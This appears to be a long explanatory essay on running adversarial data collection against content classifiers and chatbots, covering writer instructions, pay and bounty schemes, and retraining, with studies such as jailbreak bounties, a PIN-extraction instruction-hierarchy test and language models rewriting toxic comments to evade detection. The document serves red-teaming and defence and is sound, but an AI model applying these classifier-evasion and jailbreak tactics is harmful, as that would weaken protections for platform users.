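Adding examples may not help, since workers copied the pattern most heavily in several data sets whose instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied, growing pool of examples and showing each writer a different random sample from it. For adversarial data this could backfire, because if submissions are getting milder, a pool that includes recent ones will show the next writers milder examples. A developer could avoid this by having people rate the severity of each example in the pool and drawing a fixed number from each level.

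### Assigned topics and harms

Without guidance, writers tend to return to subjects they know and weaknesses they have already found. Half the time, Dinan and colleagues gave their writers a topic, such as commuting, bowling or Gouda cheese, to get more varied messages. *APEACH* (2022), a data set of hate speech written by paid workers, limits each worker to 40 texts so that a few prolific people cannot dominate the data.

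Weidinger and colleagues went further and used a template to generate new instructions for each conversation. The template had up to five parts that could vary:

- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how hard the writer should push, at a low, medium or high level
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which the writer could choose
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group.

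At the highest level, writers could beg, threaten, persuade or trick the chatbot. This part of the template sets how hard the writer tries, not how serious the harm is, so a writer can push hard for something fairly mild. A developer could also add a severity level to the template, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that people can handle only so many requirements at once, and that experts may find fixed assignments restrictive.

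The DeepMind team collected 8,360 conversations and compared a sample of them with two earlier collections whose instructions were more open-ended, one from Anthropic and one from a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject. The group on gender and race bias, which DeepMind's instructions had targeted, contained 1,013 of the 3,976 DeepMind conversations, but only 140 of Anthropic's 3,767 and 45 of DEF CON's 3,883. The open-ended collections were concentrated on other subjects, such as help with malicious acts or personal data, and did not cover a wider range overall.

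This is good evidence that assigned topics steer writers, but weaker evidence that they help writers find more failures, because the three projects attacked different models and the team did not run its own task without the template.

Assigning a severe harm may lower the success rate. For physical harm, Feffer and colleagues compared instructions that named the whole category, instructions that named loss of life, and instructions that also named a specific lethal poison. The success rate fell from 14.6% to 13.1% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five main targets, it fell from 13.9% with the broad instruction to about 5% with either of the narrower ones. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instruction had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

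Writers who choose their own subjects will probably avoid those the system guards well, even when a failure there would be the most serious. Assigning the subject prevents this, but the developer then has to pay for more failed attempts.

In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues assigned writers tactics from a list of 10 ways to write hateful text and 12 ways to write harmless text that the classifier might get wrong. Some writers produced unrealistic entries to fit the assignment. Others reused one sentence and changed only the group it attacked, partly to cover many groups and partly to repeat a trick that worked. Counting the groups made these entries look varied, but they gave the next model little new to learn. The team banned such templates, told the writers to be realistic, and in the third round had them look for real hateful posts to use as inspiration.

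### Writing from scratch or editing

Writers can also start from an existing text, and the effect depends on what the edit must achieve. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform for collecting adversarial examples. In one of its tasks, workers write original sentences that fool a model. For hate speech, the paper reports that writers made about half the entries in the last three rounds by changing an existing text just enough to reverse its label.

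Vidgen and colleagues give their full instructions for these edits, which told writers to change as little as possible. The result also had to be realistic, add variety and "firmly meet the criteria" of its new label. A writer could, for example, change the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. The word "firmly" matters because a small change could easily leave a text halfway between the labels. With that condition, two texts can differ by a few words and still be easy for people to tell apart. An edit that turns hate into permitted text produces a safe near miss. The writers had no live classifier for this work, so the instructions did not push them towards low scores.

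Other edits are meant to lower the classifier's score without changing the label. Lal and colleagues told a language model to rewrite toxic comments so that they stayed toxic but were harder for a classifier to detect. The rewritten comments fooled the classifier more often than versions with a few words swapped for synonyms, but they mostly kept to the kinds of harm already in the originals. Even the team's best method produced a comment that both fooled the classifier and added a new kind of harm only about 5% of the time.

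The starting texts therefore limit what editing can produce. A developer who wants disguised threats should give writers threats to edit, not insults. Writers may still soften a threat while disguising it, so the instructions could require the final version to be at least as serious as the original, and someone other than the writer could compare the two.

Instructions can also forbid writers from disguising harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a language model write harmful requests for testing chatbots. The model must phrase them directly, without role-play or hypothetical framing, and keep each to one to three sentences. Its requests should differ from the source material but cover the same or related harms. The limits on phrasing and length probably make the requests clearer to people, but also easier for a classifier to catch. They don't control severity, since a short, direct request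 can be for something trivial or lethal.

### One instruction written three ways

Suppose the invented forum wants posts that its classifier misses. It bans insults and threats and blocks anything that scores above 0.50. It could give its writers any of these instructions:

1. **Lowest score.** "Write a post that breaks the rule, and get its score as low as you can."
2. **Highest severity below the threshold.** "Write the most serious violation you can that scores below 0.50."
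3. **Assigned severity band.** "Write a violation in the band shown. It must score below 0.50." For each task, the forum picks one of three bands at random: a clear insult, a clear threat to someone's property or job, or a clear threat of serious injury or death.

The following is a prediction based on the studies above, not an experimental result.

| | Predicted severity | Predicted scores | Predicted variety |
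|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | Mostly mild, often ambiguous | Close to 0 | Many versions of a few indirect remarks |
| Highest severity | Mostly threats of death or injury | Just under 0.50 | Few insults or lesser threats |
| Assigned band | Spread over the three bands | Just under 0.50 | Broad across bands, narrower within each |

Under the first instruction, some writers will find politely worded death threats that score 0.02, but most will probably discover that they can get a low score faster with a sneer. Strict labellers could reject the sneers, but the forum would then be paying for a lot of unusable work.

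The second instruction removes the reason to soften a post, but gives writers no reason to get a score far below 0.50. Disguising a threat further takes effort and may make the threat less clear. The forum would get egregious posts that its classifier nearly caught, some of which it could have blocked by lowering the threshold slightly. It would need a stricter limit, such as a score below 0.05, to get posts that the classifier confidently misses. Writers would also have little reason to submit insults, which the forum still wants to block.

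Under the third instruction, the forum decides how many attempts go to each band. Writers will probably aim for the mildest post that qualifies, so the wording of each band's lower limit matters most. They will also have a reason to overstate the severity of their posts, so other people need to assign the final band. The forum could then compare how long writers take to succeed in each band and see whether retraining has made it harder to get serious threats past the classifier, which Redwood could not tell from its overall attack times. However, writers must sometimes work on a band where they have no good ideas, so they may find the worst post sooner under the second instruction.

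The forum could test these predictions by randomly assigning each writer one of the three instructions, paying them all the same hourly rate, and having other people rate the posts for severity and clarity without knowing which instruction produced them. If the posts from the lowest-score group were as severe and as clear as the others, the wording of the goal would matter less than dmz suspected.

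## Deciding what to pay writers for

A developer can describe the examples it wants in the instructions, but writers who are paid by results will also notice which examples earn the most per hour. If a sneer takes 12 minutes to write and pays as much as a disguised threat that takes 30, many writers will submit sneers even when the developer has asked for threats.

Writers are motivated by more than money. Those in the study by Dinan and colleagues competed for game points with no cash value. But a developer can easily find the weak points of a payment rule by working out what a writer who cared only about hourly pay would do.

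### What an hour of work earns

Suppose a writer for the invented forum can produce two kinds of post that the classifier passes. A sneer takes 12 minutes and scores 0.02, and labellers confirm 60% of sneers as insults. A disguised threat of injury takes 30 minutes and scores 0.20, and labellers confirm 95% of them. In an hour, the writer can produce either five sneers, of which labellers confirm an average of three, or two threats, of which they confirm an average of 1.9. These figures are invented.

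| Payment rule | An hour of sneers | An hour of threats |
|---|---|---|
| $24 an hour | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| $5 for each post that the classifier passes | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| $8 for each confirmed violation | $24.00 | $15.20 |
| $8 × (1 − score) for each confirmed violation | $23.52 | $12.16 |
| $8 for a confirmed insult, $16 for a confirmed threat of injury | $24.00 | $30.40 |

Under hourly pay, writers earn the same for borderline and egregious posts, so the instructions have the most influence on which kind they write. But a writer who tries hard earns no more than one who doesn't, and the forum has to watch how much each person produces.

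A flat fee favours whatever is quickest to write, which here is sneers. Paying only for confirmed violations narrows the gap in earnings between sneers and threats, because labellers reject many of the sneers, but writers still earn more from sneers. The bonus for a low score widens the gap again in this example, because the classifier scores the sneer lower than the threat. Only the severity bonus makes threats pay better, and the forum must then pay people to judge severity.

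Two other pay rules depend on what other writers have done. A novelty bonus pays more for a tactic or subject that nobody has submitted before, so a writer earns less by repeating a trick that works. It doesn't favor threats over sneers, because a new kind of either earns the bonus. A shared prize pool divides a fixed sum among everyone who succeeds at a task, so a writer earns the most on tasks where few others succeed. Those may or may not be the tasks with the most serious violations.

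### The break-even premium

The severity bonus in the table doubles the fee, which is more than the forum needs to pay. The smallest premium that works follows from the writer's hourly earnings. If an example takes t minutes, labellers confirm it with probability p, and a confirmed example earns a fee w, then

hourly earnings = 60 × p × w / t

Let e stand for egregious examples and b for borderline ones. The two kinds earn the same per hour when

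w_e / w_b = (t_e / t_b) × (p_b / p_e)

On the forum, this is (30/12) × (0.60/0.95), or about 1.58. If an insult pays $8, a threat must pay more than $12.63 for a writer to be better off writing threats.

Times from the Redwood project allow a rough calculation. Its contractors needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier with the tool, and one researcher, Nate Thomas, needed about 40 minutes to get an unmistakable death past it. If Redwood had paid for every passage that the classifier passed, the break-even premium for egregious examples would have been 40/26, or about 1.5. Labellers marked 62% of the tool-assisted training examples as injuries, and it is reasonable to assume that they would confirm 95% of plainly described deaths. If Redwood had paid only for confirmed passages, the premium would therefore have been about 1.0, so it could have made egregious examples worth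 writing just by refusing to pay for unconfirmed ones.

The inputs are too weak to support that conclusion. The 40 minutes come from one researcher and one example, while the 26 minutes average over everything the contractors found, which included some fairly plain injuries. The calculation may also count the rejected passages twice, because other contractors had checked the successes behind the 26-minute figure. Small changes in the assumptions move the result a good deal:

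| Assumption | Break-even premium |
|---|---|
| Every success earns the fee | 1.5 |
| Only confirmed examples earn it; labellers confirm 62% of borderline ones | 1.0 |
| The same, but they confirm 79%, the share that dmz gave | 1.3 |
| The 26 minutes already include time spent on rejected passages | 1.6 |
| Labellers confirm 62%, but an egregious example takes an hour, as Redwood's paper said of a close variant | 1.5 |

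On these figures the premium would have been modest, perhaps between nothing and 60%. A developer can get a better estimate from a timed pilot in which the same writers produce a few dozen examples of each kind and labellers check the results. The premium should be somewhat above break-even, because at break-even a writer has no reason to prefer either kind. The developer will also need to update it after each retraining. If the new classifier catches plain threats better than sneers, t_e rises faster than t_b, and a premium that used to be high enough becomes too low.

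### What Redwood paid

The accounts of the Redwood project don't include an hourly rate or the terms of the bounty that Astral Codex Ten mentioned, so we can't tell from them how much the writers earned or what they were paid for. Redwood recorded the hours that writers spent on its main measurement, which is consistent with hourly pay but doesn't prove it.

These gaps matter for dmz's suspicion that bad incentives produced the borderline data. If the writers earned a flat fee for each success, the table of forum earnings predicts the drift he described. If they earned an hourly wage with no bonus, they earned no more for hinting at an old injury than for vividly describing a death, so the instruction to lower the score and the number on the screen must have led them to write borderline examples. The case for changing what writers earn therefore needs other evidence.

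### Measured and unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom give a general explanation of why a bonus for one quality can damage another. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured task leads the worker to put less effort into the unmeasured one, because time spent on it earns no bonus. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

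The best contract may therefore have no bonus. If the unmeasured task is essential and people will do a reasonable amount of both tasks for a fixed wage, even a small bonus on the measured task can leave the employer worse off. This argument doesn't apply to people who do nothing without a bonus, because they will neglect both tasks on a fixed wage.

Writers of adversarial examples are in much the same position. Software measures the classifier's score instantly and for free, but other people have to spend time judging severity and clarity. A bonus for low scores is therefore the cheapest to run, but also the most likely to draw effort away from severity. Under this model of incentives, a developer's two sensible choices are to pay by the hour and rely on the instructions, or to pay for measuring severity and include it in the bonus.

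### Paying by the size of the model's error

Beat the Machine has the best-documented bonus tied to the score. In this system, Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. They tried several versions of the rules, some of which failed.

In the first version, a worker earned 1 cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Other people judged the pages, so workers waited a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second version showed the classifier's answer immediately and awarded provisional points, which became cash once the judges agreed.

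Workers then went for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The team mainly wanted hateful pages that the classifier had passed, but these were much harder to find because harmless pages are far more common. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting that the classifier was wrong about each one.

The team responded by splitting the work into two tasks, one for each kind of error. Workers looking for missed hateful pages could no longer earn anything from false alarms, and the software could immediately reject any page the classifier had clearly flagged as hateful. The forum could likewise set separate tasks for insults and threats. Writers assigned to threats would earn nothing for insults, so the forum wouldn't need to decide how much more to pay for a threat than for an insult.

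Only after this split did Attenberg and colleagues scale the bonus to the size of the error. They describe the scale in words, and the simplest formula that fits their examples is

bonus = 50 cents × (1 − q)

where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier is certain that a hateful page is harmless, q is 0 and the worker gets the full 50 cents. If it is 75% confident in the wrong answer, q is 0.25 and the bonus is 37.5 cents. The rule even pays a little when the classifier is right but unsure. A hateful page that it rates 60% likely to be hateful would earn 20 cents. A journal version of the work followed in 2015, and Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, describe its reward in the same way, as proportional to the size of the failure.

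The search was good value. Workers also looked for adult content, and more than 25% of the pages they submitted were classifier errors, compared with 16% of a random sample spread across the range of scores. At the 27% success rate for hate speech, an average submission cost at most about 14 cents in bonuses. However, the team did not run a comparison group with a flat bonus, so its results can't show how much scaling the bonus contributed. Workers might have found many of the same pages just by knowing that they were supposed to fool a classifier.

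The errors also followed patterns. A new model that the team trained only on pages from the search could tell the missed violations from the false alarms fairly accurately. A model trained on errors from the random sample did worse at the same task, and neither model worked well on the other's errors. Paying people to look for confident errors therefore produced a different kind of data, and the patterns suggest that a classifier could learn from it. But in a talk the same year, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) reported that the team had not managed to add the errors to the existing classifier without making it worse.

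The formula doesn't account for severity, because q comes entirely from the classifier. Applied to the forum, it would pay 49 cents for "What a brave choice of topic", provided labellers called it an insult, and the same for the courteous threat to break someone's legs, because both score 0.02. A plain threat to break someone's legs that scores 0.47 would earn only 26.5 cents, a little over half as much as the mild sneer.

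The forum could correct this by having people rate severity from 0 to 1 and multiplying the bonus by the rating. The sneer, rated 0.1, would earn about 5 cents, and the courteous threat, rated 0.9, would earn 44 cents. Multiplying works better than adding here because if the forum paid up to 25 cents for each measure and added the two amounts, the sneer would still earn 27 cents, nearly all of it for fooling the classifier.

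### Paying for failures that are new

Ipeirotis gives a reason to pay for novelty as well. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues asked workers to find example pages for training new classifiers, with no extra reward for unusual ones. After a while, new submissions resembled old ones and stopped improving the classifier. Tests on the collected data still gave excellent results, because the test pages had the same gaps as the training pages.

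Beat the Machine had a similar problem. Once workers found a hole in the classifier, such as pornography in several languages, they kept returning to it. By the time of the talk, Ipeirotis had three levels of reward:

- the highest for an error that the classifier made with confidence and that the team could not have predicted
- a medium reward for a confident error of a kind the team already knew about
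- a low reward when the classifier was already unsure.

Since the errors followed patterns, a second model could learn to predict where the classifier would fail, and the developer could use those predictions to decide which errors count as already known. Ipeirotis also planned to estimate how often each new kind of error occurs on the web and to pay more for the common ones, although a rare error can be the most serious.

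A developer can also direct the search without changing the pay. In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), workers get a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident decisions. For film reviews, the rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The worker sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker reports it as an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit it until it is negative but still fits the rule, or gives up.

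Vandenhof and Law valued the results with a simple formula:

value of a task = 1 if it turns up a confident error, otherwise 0, minus the cost of the worker's action

This measures the value to the developer, not the worker's pay. On film reviews, food reviews and text messages, the method produced between 32% and 69% more value than the automated search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Showing workers the rules helped a great deal on the food reviews and text messages but not on the film reviews, probably because the film review rules described the model poorly. The team had removed part of the training data so that there would be plenty of errors to find, so the gains may be smaller for a classifier with fewer gaps.

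The formula counts every discovery as 1, so a missed insult counts as much as a missed death threat. A developer could replace the 1 with a severity rating and send workers to the rules that turn up the most serious errors. The developer would then rely less on the bonus to steer workers toward those errors.

### Raising the bonus as the model improves

A fee that is fair at the start becomes too low once retraining makes the classifier harder to fool. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) raised its payments from round to round for this reason. Writers read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. They tried to make a language model choose the wrong label. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

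Writers earned a standard rate, plus a bonus if the model was wrong and other people agreed with the writer's label. The bonus didn't depend on how wrong the model was, so a writer who had narrowly fooled it had no need to make the statement stranger to push the probabilities further.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed example | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

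Given these times, the bonus would have had to be about 78% higher in the second round than in the first for writers to earn as much from it per hour. Examples took less time to write in the third round than in the second, possibly because the third round drew on a wider range of texts.

This task shows that writers will keep working on a harder target for a bonus that depends on other people's agreement. About half of their apparent successes failed that check in the later rounds and earned only the standard rate. Nothing in the task was harmful, so it provides no evidence on severity.

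Making all of a writer's pay depend on confirmation is riskier. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 comments by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and found that the workers saw rejection of their work as a major risk. Poorly designed tasks and unclear instructions were among the causes of unfair rejections. If a content rule is vague, a writer can lose an hour's pay because two labellers read it differently. Experienced writers may leave, or stick to the few kinds of example they know will be confirmed. A standard rate plus a bonus for confirmed examples spreads the risk between writer and developer.

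### A prize pool that grows with difficulty

OpenAI paid people from a shared pool to attack three versions of a chatbot. The attacks tested how well the training in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) had taught a model to follow the more trusted instruction when two conflict. For example, the company that runs a chatbot might forbid it to reveal a PIN, and the attacker, writing as an ordinary user, would try to get the PIN anyway. A short program checked whether each attack had worked, so success did not depend on anyone's judgment.

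The 127 attackers worked remotely from across the United States, and their education ranged from a high-school diploma to a PhD. Each got ten assignments, each pairing one of the three systems with one of 19 types of task. On top of base pay, OpenAI funded a bonus pool for each pairing, shared by everyone who succeeded. It added $30 to the pool for every person assigned to the pairing. Most pairings had 17 people, so the usual pool was $510.

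A writer's share depends on how many others succeed. The last column below is calculated from the success rates, assuming successes were spread evenly across the pools.

| System | Attackers who succeeded | Average tries | Share of the pool per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 33 | about $83 |
| Model after the new training | 11.7% | 52 | about $256 |
| The same, with a second model checking its answers | 7.1% | 43 | about $423 |

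On this assumption, an attacker could expect about $30 from an assignment on any of the models, because the payout rises as the chance of winning falls. With a flat fee of $83 per success, the expected bonus would have dropped from $30 on the original model to about $6 on the best-protected one. The pool therefore removes the reason to put less effort into hard targets. Its payouts also adjust automatically, whereas Nie and colleagues had to decide how much to raise theirs.

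Guo and colleagues also chose the pool because they wanted to prevent attackers from sharing successful methods, since sharing would make individual attackers look more able than they were. With a pool, an attacker who tells others about a successful method has to split the money with them.

They take the larger number of tries against the trained model as a sign of greater effort. That may be right, but attackers who haven't yet succeeded have to keep trying, so the average number of tries would probably rise under any payment rule. All the attackers worked under the same rule, so the results can't show that the pool motivated them better than a fee would have.

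A pool rewards difficulty, which isn't the same as severity. If the forum paid for sneers and threats from one pool, writers would earn equal shares for either and would choose whichever was quicker to write. The forum could instead set up a separate pool for each severity band. If few people managed to disguise a death threat, each of them would earn a large share, and the forum would not have to estimate the break-even premium in advance. But if a band is so hard that writers expect nobody to win, they will give up early, and the forum will learn little about how safe the classifier is against the most serious posts.

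### Bounties for severe and general failures

Some AI companies define serious failures in advance so that they don't have to rate severity afterward. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave outside attackers ten forbidden questions about dangerous subjects. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method of prompting that would get a chatbot protected by classifiers to answer all ten in detail. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. The classifiers also refused many harmless requests, which made the attackers' task harder than it would be against a product that ordinary people could use.

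Anthropic then opened an improved version with eight levels to the public for a week in February 2025. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several different prompts.

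In these programmes, the choice of questions sets the severity, because attackers earn nothing for getting the chatbot to answer a milder question. They must also get a detailed answer, so a vague hint doesn't count. Anthropic's public test paid twice as much for one general method as for separate tricks, and OpenAI's programme paid 2.5 times as much. The premium makes sense if one method that works on everything is more dangerous than ten separate tricks, but neither figure measures how much extra work the general method took.

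Large prizes for rare successes are good for finding out whether a serious failure exists. They are less suited to collecting training data, because a classifier needs many varied examples and these prizes may produce only a handful. Under an all-or-nothing prize, someone who gets seven answers out of ten also earns nothing, even though those seven may reveal a serious weakness. If the company runs the test on its own servers, it can save every attempt and still learn from the partial successes.

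The forum could offer a similar bounty by listing ten serious threats and paying for a single way to disguise all of them. Ordinary paid writing would still be useful, because the bounty wouldn't cover threats that nobody had thought to list.

### How writers can game the rules

Duplicates are the simplest problem. A writer who has disguised one threat successfully can change the name and the weapon and submit it again. The second version takes two minutes instead of thirty, so a writer who gets the full fee for each version earns far more per hour. Software can catch close copies, but a writer can evade it by rewording more of the post and keeping the disguise. Ipeirotis's medium reward for known kinds of error is a reasonable compromise, because a few variations on a disguise are useful for training but a fiftieth isn't. The forum could pay the full fee for the first three posts that use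 a disguise and a quarter of it for each later one, with a person deciding whether two disguises are the same.

Severity bonuses give writers a reason to exaggerate. Even when other people rate the examples, a writer may learn that gory details impress them and add blood to a threat that was already clear. Raters can resist this if the scale is based on consequences, such as a bruise, a hospital stay or a death, and if they don't know how much the writer earns for each rating. Severity bands with a clear lower limit also help, because extra gore within a band earns nothing.

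Withheld tactics are harder to spot. If the fee rises every round, as it did for Nie and colleagues, a writer who finds two tricks in the first round might use one and save the other, hoping it will still work when it pays more. The developer then retrains on incomplete data and believes the classifier is safer than it is. A writer who waits risks someone else submitting the trick first, or retraining happening to block it, so a novelty bonus paid only to the first person to submit a tactic makes waiting less attractive.

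A shared pool creates a similar problem, because each writer gains from keeping methods secret from the others. Secrecy is useful when the developer wants to measure individual attackers' ability, as OpenAI did. But when the developer wants training data, secrecy means several people may spend hours rediscovering the same trick. *Learning and Incentives* found a related effect among Bitcoin miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Some ways of dividing the rewards lead miners to delay reporting completed work because they earn more that way. Writers may behave differently, but the finding shows that a sharing rule can encourage people to delay useful work even when everyone in the group wants it done.

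Paying writers to explain their tactics would reduce the loss. Nie and colleagues already asked their writers to say why they thought each successful example had fooled the model. The forum could also pay a fee whenever another writer uses an explained tactic to disguise a more serious threat. This would give writers a reason to share the tactics they find and to apply each other's tactics to content worse than a sneer.

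## Choosing writers, giving them tools and retraining between rounds

Besides setting instructions and pay, a developer can affect what writers find by choosing whom to hire, what software to give them and how often to retrain the classifier they attack. Two writers with the same instructions and fee can still submit very different posts, because one may know more ways to disguise a violation or may keep looking for new ones after the first has worked. Nate Thomas got a description of an unmistakable death past Redwood's classifier with the same tool that Redwood's contractors used.

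### A few writers can dominate the data

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had one group of online workers attack an unchanging model for 20 rounds of about a day each. The share of attempts that fooled the model still varied from round to round, because different people took part and some were better at fooling it than others.

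Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in interviews that a person's discipline also shaped whether they treated attacking a model as open-ended exploration or as a classification task. People who explore may find stranger failures, while those who think in categories may cover the known harms more evenly.

If a few people write most of the data, the classifier can learn their habits instead of the rule. Vidgen and colleagues noticed this in their second round, when they had ten writers. The classifier did well on new entries by people whose earlier work it had trained on, but substantially worse on entries by people whose work it had never seen. From then on, about half of each test set came from writers who were not in the training data.

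Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, so we can estimate how much a model gains from having trained on the same writers' work. Before training on any of the adversarial data, the language model RoBERTa got 32.8% of the whole test set right and 33.7% of the reserved writers' examples, so these were no harder than the rest. After training on all three rounds, it got 53.7% and 49.7%, a gain of 20.9 points on the whole set but only 16 on the reserved writers' examples. Nearly a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore depended on having seen the same people's work before. The true effect is probably larger, because the whole set includes the reserved writers' examples.

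The next person to post a disguised threat on the invented forum will be someone whose writing the classifier hasn't seen, so the forum should keep some writers' posts out of training and report the results on them separately. It could also limit how many posts each person submits, as *APEACH* did. But a strict limit would cut off the best attackers early, and limiting how often a writer can reuse one disguise would make better use of their skill.

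### What support does to difficulty and severity

The most common form of support is immediate feedback from the classifier. Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 statements with no model, 11,000 with a fixed model and 11,000 with a model that they retrained after every round. Other workers checked the statements, and the team discarded spam and statements on which too many people disagreed. It discarded 30% of the statements written with no model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one. Feedback made the statements harder for the model and probably a little less clear to people.

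How much feedback writers get may matter. Redwood showed its writers the classifier's score. A developer could instead show only whether the classifier passed the text, so that writers who have succeeded can't see a score to keep lowering.

Software that suggests edits can speed up attacks, as Redwood's tool did. But if it ranks edits only by their effect on the classifier's score, it will tend to rank highest those that make the violation milder.

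Developers can also give people finished candidates and ask them only to confirm the label. This is quick, but no candidate can be more severe than the most severe text in the collection it comes from. Drafts written by a language model are similarly limited because a model that avoids explicit threats will tend to write mild ones. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) report in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* that earlier research found generated suggestions can make writers faster and more successful at fooling a model. But a higher success rate could also come from milder drafts.

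### Four kinds of support in one German data set

Goldzycher and colleagues built GAHD, a German data set of 10,996 examples of hate speech and permitted text, over four rounds, giving writers a different kind of support in each. They hired seven people for 30 hours each and added two more for the last round. The team showed writers whether they had fooled the classifier and instructed them to write clear cases and avoid the grey area of the definition of hate speech.

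In the first round, writers had no other help. For the second, the team machine-translated Vidgen and colleagues' English examples and kept the translations that the German classifier got wrong. The writers confirmed or rejected these and could write new examples inspired by them.

The third round used a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so anything the classifier flagged was probably a false alarm. It flagged 8,056 sentences, and people reviewed them, starting with the highest-confidence ones. In the fourth round, each writer received about 300 difficult examples and changed them just enough to reverse the label.

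| Round and support | Examples | Hateful | New texts that fooled the classifier | Agreement between checkers (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | 2,175 | 46.0% | 41.3% | 0.83 |
| 2. Translated candidates | 4,134 | 73.6% | 34.5% | 0.99, on 138 new texts |
| 3. Newspaper sentences | 3,227 | 1.5% | none written | not given |
| 4. Examples to edit | 1,460 | 39.4% | 37.8% of edits | 0.89 |

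The writers reported their hours after each round, but Goldzycher and colleagues do not publish them by round, so readers cannot compare the rounds by examples per hour. Success rates allow a partial comparison. Writers needed about 2.4 attempts per success in the first round and 2.6 edits per success in the fourth. Nearly every translated or newspaper candidate had fooled the classifier before a person saw it, so people only had to check those candidates, which make up about two thirds of the data set.

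Agreement stayed high in GAHD but fell sharply after the second round in the English project. The two projects measured agreement differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but GAHD is some evidence that retraining doesn't have to make examples ambiguous when writers are told to write clear ones.

To compare the rounds fairly, the team added 800 examples from each round to the original training data and tested the resulting classifiers on HateCheck, a set of short constructed sentences. The table gives accuracy overall and on two kinds of sentence.

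| Examples added to the original data | All of HateCheck | Direct threats | Neutral sentences naming a protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 93.6% | 35.7% |
| 800 from round 1 | 79.6% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| 800 from round 2 | 78.0% | 99.3% | 4.3% |
| 800 from round 3 | 74.7% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| 800 from round 4 | 78.1% | 55.7% | 93.6% |
| 800 from all rounds | 86.6% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| The full training set of 7,701 | 89.0% | 93.6% | 94.3% |

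The mixed sample produced about four fifths of the full data set's gain with about a tenth of the examples. It also did much better than 800 examples from the first round alone, so variety in how people collected the examples mattered more than the number of examples.

Rounds 2 and 4 look equally useful by overall score, but the classifier trained on the edited examples was much worse than the original at catching the worst content. It missed 44% of direct threats, while the original missed only 6%. The original also flagged most neutral sentences that named a protected group, so it may have caught more threats partly by flagging almost any sentence that named one.

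Goldzycher and colleagues suggest that the large share of hateful examples in round 2 explains its unusual effects. The same reasoning fits round 3, where nearly everything was permitted. It fits rounds 1 and 4 less well, because they had fairly similar shares of hateful text but very different effects on threats.

*Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024), the project's final report, found that handwritten examples helped more per example than ones people had merely confirmed. But confirmed examples are cheaper, which can make up for the difference. The source also matters to a developer looking for severe misses, because it limits which errors can turn up. Newspaper sentences can teach a classifier to stop flagging news reports, but they will hardly ever contain a threat that it missed.

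### What happens when the classifier changes

On the forum, retraining would affect the writers in steps:

1. A writer discovers that the classifier passes very courteous threats, and submits several.
2. The forum trains a new classifier on them, and it catches most threats of this kind.
3. The writer's next courteous threats fail, so the time needed for each success goes up.
4. The writer looks for a new disguise or switches to milder content.

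A writer's success rate may recover just as well with milder content as with a new disguise, but milder content makes the forum's data set more borderline, while a new disguise makes it more varied.

The four rounds by Vidgen and colleagues show signs of both responses. They tested a classifier trained only on first-round data and averaged its F1 scores for hateful and permitted entries. The average was 92 on first-round entries but 48 on third-round entries and 52 on fourth-round entries, because the classifier had learned from what writers did in the first round and they later changed their approach.

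The share of entries that fooled the current classifier also changed. (The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and permitted entries, but only the order below fits the totals.)

| Share that fooled the classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Permitted | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| All hateful | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
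| Threatening language | not recorded | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Animosity | not recorded | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% |

The classifier became harder to fool overall, but after the second round the improvement came entirely from permitted entries. Writers got hateful entries past the third and fourth classifiers slightly more often than past the second.

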